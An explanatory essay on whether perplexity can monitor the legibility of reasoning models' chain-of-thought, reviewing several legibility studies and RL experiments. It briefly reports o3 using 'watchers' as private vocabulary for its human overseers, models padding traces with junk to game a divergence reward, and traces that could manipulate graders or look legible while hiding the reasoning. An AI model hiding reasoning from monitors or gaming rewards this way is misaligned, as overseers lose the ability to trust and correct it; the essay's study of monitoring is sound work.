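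The experiment doesn't show that the odd words themselves helped, because the cut also removed any readable reasoning that came later, as one commenter on the post pointed out. Jose repeated the test with chunks of 500 characters and got similar results, so the loss did not come from readable text that shared a large chunk with nonsense. But the repeat also removed everything after the cut. The commenter proposed deleting only the illegible content and fine-tuning the model on the cleaned traces, and was 90% confident that performance would fall by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger fall for traces as illegible as o3's, but neither had run the experiment.

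Jose also sampled 100 answers from QwQ to each question and measured the correlation between a trace's legibility and the correctness of its answer. It was positive for some questions and negative for others, and averaged 0.061. He argues that if the illegible text were a more efficient private code, illegible traces should have led to correct answers more often. He thinks it more likely that the strange tokens help to trigger the next step without containing any reasoning themselves. Even if perplexity matched his legibility grades perfectly, it would therefore barely help identify which of QwQ's answers are correct.

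The legibility grades are open to dispute too. Another commenter had trouble reproducing R1's illegibility and found that different grading models gave inconsistent scores, possibly because some marked down Chinese text that made sense in context. Emmons and colleagues gave R1 an average legibility of 99.2% and Qwen3 235B 97.3%, and graded no trace below 2 out of 4. They graded whole traces, included only correct answers, and used three benchmarks besides GPQA. Jose's sampling results suggest that restricting the test to correct answers explains little of the difference, at least for QwQ. Running both graders on the same traces would show how much the choice of grader and the length of the graded text matter.

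### Tests that use a reader

Besides legibility, Emmons and colleagues grade coverage, meaning whether a trace contains every step needed to reach the answer. The two grades are independent, so a trace in a language the user cannot read could still get full marks for coverage. The researchers use only difficult problems, because on an easy one the trace may be a rationalization that the model didn't need.

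To check the grader, they damaged good traces in known ways. Legibility fell to between 0 and 50% when, for example, they encoded the text in Base64 or replaced words with random ones while keeping the grammar. Removing an important step lowered coverage but often left legibility unchanged. A perplexity score would probably detect the random words but miss the removed step. Suppose a trace of 1,000 tokens averages 0.4 nats per token, and the 50 tokens of its crucial step average 0.8. Removing the step lowers the average to about 0.38, and a few extra nats at the gap would barely change that, so the trace would look slightly more predictable than the original.

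A trace's language can also affect its legibility and perplexity differently. If a model answers an English question with reasoning entirely in fluent Chinese, the trace gets a legibility grade of 0, but a scoring model trained on plenty of Chinese might give it a low perplexity.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) measures legibility by the performance of weaker models instead of a grade. The researchers collected 84,396 traces from 12 reasoning models on mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school admissions questions. They cut each trace at regular points and had two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, finish each partial trace. A trace scores well if the small models often reach the right answer, averaged over all the cut-off points. The ranking of the reasoning models stayed much the same when the researchers used only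 partial traces in which the correct answer had not yet appeared.

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, with 81% of the questions right, and had the least repetitive traces, but it ranked 11th for how much its traces helped the small models. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first, although its traces were among the longest and most repetitive. The study didn't measure perplexity, but repetition usually lowers it, so Kimi's traces would probably score low partly because of repetition that wastes a reader's time.

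The researchers then asked small models to judge whether complete traces were correct. In mathematics, when the small models flagged a trace as wrong, they were more often right if it came from a reasoning model whose traces had helped in the first test. The rank correlation was 0.90 for traces with inserted errors and 0.87 for traces with the reasoning models' own errors. In graduate-level science, no such relationship remained after the researchers controlled for length, possibly because the small models lacked the facts needed to check the reasoning. The study tested no human readers, who might rank the traces' legibility differently than small models do.

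### Nonsense produced in training

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the SPAR research program, tried to produce illegible reasoning on purpose. The researchers trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that had learned to reason by imitating R1. In one set of runs on school arithmetic, they raised the sampling temperature during training to 1.5 and added a small reward for unpredictable text. The models wrote more and more strange tokens, while their accuracy rose or stayed the same. At a temperature of 1.3, or without the extra reward, the strange tokens almost disappeared. In longer runs on a larger mathematics collection, a temperature of 1.5 produced strange tokens without the extra reward, and the model kept writing some of them even when sampled at a temperature of 1.

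One problem asks how many weeks Carrie must babysit, at $80 a week, to afford an $800 phone if she can trade in her old one for $240. The model's trace contains fragments of computer code, emoji and words in several languages, sometimes in the middle of a sentence. Among these fragments, the model correctly subtracts 240 from 800, divides 560 by 80 and gets seven weeks. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to ignore the nonsense, since the reasoning it needed was always there in plain English.

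They did not measure perplexity, but a frozen scorer would almost certainly give such a trace a high score. If 100 tokens of sound arithmetic average 0.3 nats and ten stray tokens are added at 12 nats each, the average rises to 1.36 nats and the perplexity from 1.3 to 3.9. An alarm would be justified because something odd did happen in training, but it would be wrong to infer that nobody could follow the reasoning.

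In other runs, the researchers rewarded the model for KL divergence from its starting point, reversing the usual penalty. The models often solved the problem in normal language and then filled hundreds of tokens with repeated punctuation or copies of the boxed answer. Adding junk where it could not affect the answer seems to have been the easiest way to diverge. When the sampling temperature during training was 0.3, the traces often stayed fully legible despite the same reward.

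These runs' scores are harder to guess. A token adds to the divergence only if the starting model gives it a lower probability than the trained model does, so the starting model probably gave the first symbols of the tail a low probability. It might have given later ones a high probability, because GPT-2 gave a repeated phrase a higher probability each time it recurred. Suppose the solution is 200 tokens at 0.3 nats each, and the tail is 800 tokens. If the first ten tokens of the tail average 8 nats and the rest average 0.02, the perplexity of the whole text is about 1.17, lower than the 1.35 of the solution alone. If the starting model never predicted the pattern well and the tail averaged 3 nats per token, the perplexity would be about 11.7. Scoring the saved outputs would show which case is closer.

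### Four combinations of score and readability

These experiments and the earlier ones include every combination of score and readability. Most placements in this table are inferences from the wording, because few of the researchers measured perplexity.

| Perplexity | A reader can follow the text | A reader cannot follow it, or it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Routine arithmetic in plain English | Repetition loops, empty reasoning, familiar words with a private meaning |
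| High | Transcribed speech, clipped notes, sound reasoning between stray tokens | Random tokens, R1's most garbled passages |

Low perplexity and good readability often go together. One SPAR model trained at a temperature of 0.3 worked out the value of a roomful of toys as $20 for the cars, $15 for the action figures and $15 for the doll. Short sentences that reuse the words of the question are easy for a reader to follow and for a scoring model to predict. Most traces from current models probably look like this, so perplexity can seem to measure legibility.

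Repetition loops are the clearest example of text that has low perplexity but isn't readable, and GPT-2's had a perplexity of about 1.5. Empty reasoning is harder to notice. In another SPAR experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for correct answers close to 50 tokens long. By the end of training, it had mostly stopped doing useful calculations. One problem asked how far ahead A finishes in a 200-meter race that A runs in 18 seconds, 7 seconds faster than B. The trace includes the lines "The difference in their race times is known. The result is 14 meters." The right answer is 56 meters, because B needs 25 seconds for the race and has run only 144 meters when A finishes. Each sentence is grammatical and unsurprising, but the trace contains no calculation for a reader to check.

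Words can also change their meaning without becoming improbable. Jose notes that o3 used "watchers" in some suspicious traces to mean its human overseers. Even if the word had a surprisal of 7 nats when it first appeared in a trace of 2,000 tokens, it would raise the average surprisal by only 0.0035 nats. A reader who didn't know the private meaning could misunderstand the sentence, and a perplexity score would not show the problem. Human listeners had the same trouble with "Mike has a hat" in Lazaridou and colleagues' experiment.

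High perplexity can likewise come from text that is clear but unusual. One of Jose's examples of compressed wording, from a programming trace, includes the sentence "But tests only call verify and assert ok." It drops articles and treats function names as ordinary words, which probably raises its surprisal, but a programmer who had seen the code could follow it. Transcribed speech is another example if the guess about its score is right.

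Text that nobody can follow normally has high perplexity, and a perplexity monitor works best on such text. R1's line about Mom would stand out under almost any scorer. The scores still have to be interpreted correctly, because Binoculars rated random tokens as more human-like than real human writing.

### Uses that remain

Perplexity takes less compute than the alternatives. It needs one pass through a scoring model, whereas a language-model judge has to read the trace and write a verdict. The weaker-reader test takes even more compute, because small models have to continue the trace from a cut after about every third sentence. With two small models, a trace of 150 sentences requires about 100 continuations of up to 1,024 tokens each. Perplexity is also repeatable, because the same frozen weights, tokens and context give the same number apart from tiny rounding differences, whereas a company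 that hosts a judge can change or retire it between measurements.

Perplexity also doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. Graders can disagree about the same traces, as the commenter on Jose's post found. Emmons and colleagues say that their evaluation does not check whether a model has put text in its trace to manipulate the grade. Such text can't persuade a scoring model to give a better grade, because the model only measures how predictable the text is, though predictable filler would still lower the score. Perplexity can also change while a judge's grades stay near the top of the scale. All five models that Emmons and colleagues tested had average legibility above 97%, which leaves little room to show a small decline. Perplexity still isn't neutral, because someone has to choose the scoring model, and that model's training data affects every score.

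The best-supported use of the score is to track how one model changes, with the same scorer, problems and sampling settings at every checkpoint. An alarm should respond to falls as well as rises, because empty reasoning can lower the score, as loops do. Also recording the model's own log-perplexity would show whether a change came from entropy or divergence, but a steady score would not rule out drift in Sullivan and Koller's sense.

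Perplexity can also flag single passages, which helps with traces that start well and become garbled later. Suppose 200 garbled tokens average 6 nats in a trace of 10,000 tokens, and the rest average 0.4. The perplexity of the whole trace rises only from 1.49 to 1.67, a difference that a harder problem might also produce. In a 200-token window over the garbled part, the average is 6 nats, 15 times the normal level. Windows also allow the same stretch of a trace to be compared across checkpoints, so longer traces do not look worse just because they have more late passages.

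Using perplexity as a reward is much harder to defend. Jose cites research in which reinforcement learning improved when it ignored the 80% of tokens where the model was least uncertain. In that research, the most important tokens tended to link one line of reasoning to the next. A reward for low perplexity could discourage these tokens and encourage repetition. Jose also warns that training for legible traces might make them look good without changing what the model is thinking.

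Monitoring therefore requires reading the traces as well as scoring their perplexity. If the judge sees only the passages with the highest perplexity, it will catch nonsense but miss low-scoring problems such as the loop, the empty race calculation and the word with a private meaning. A better sample would include high-scoring, low-scoring and randomly chosen passages from each checkpoint, and people would check some of the judge's grades. Over time, comparing the grades with the scores would show whether a rise in perplexity came with less legible traces from that model or only a new way of writing.
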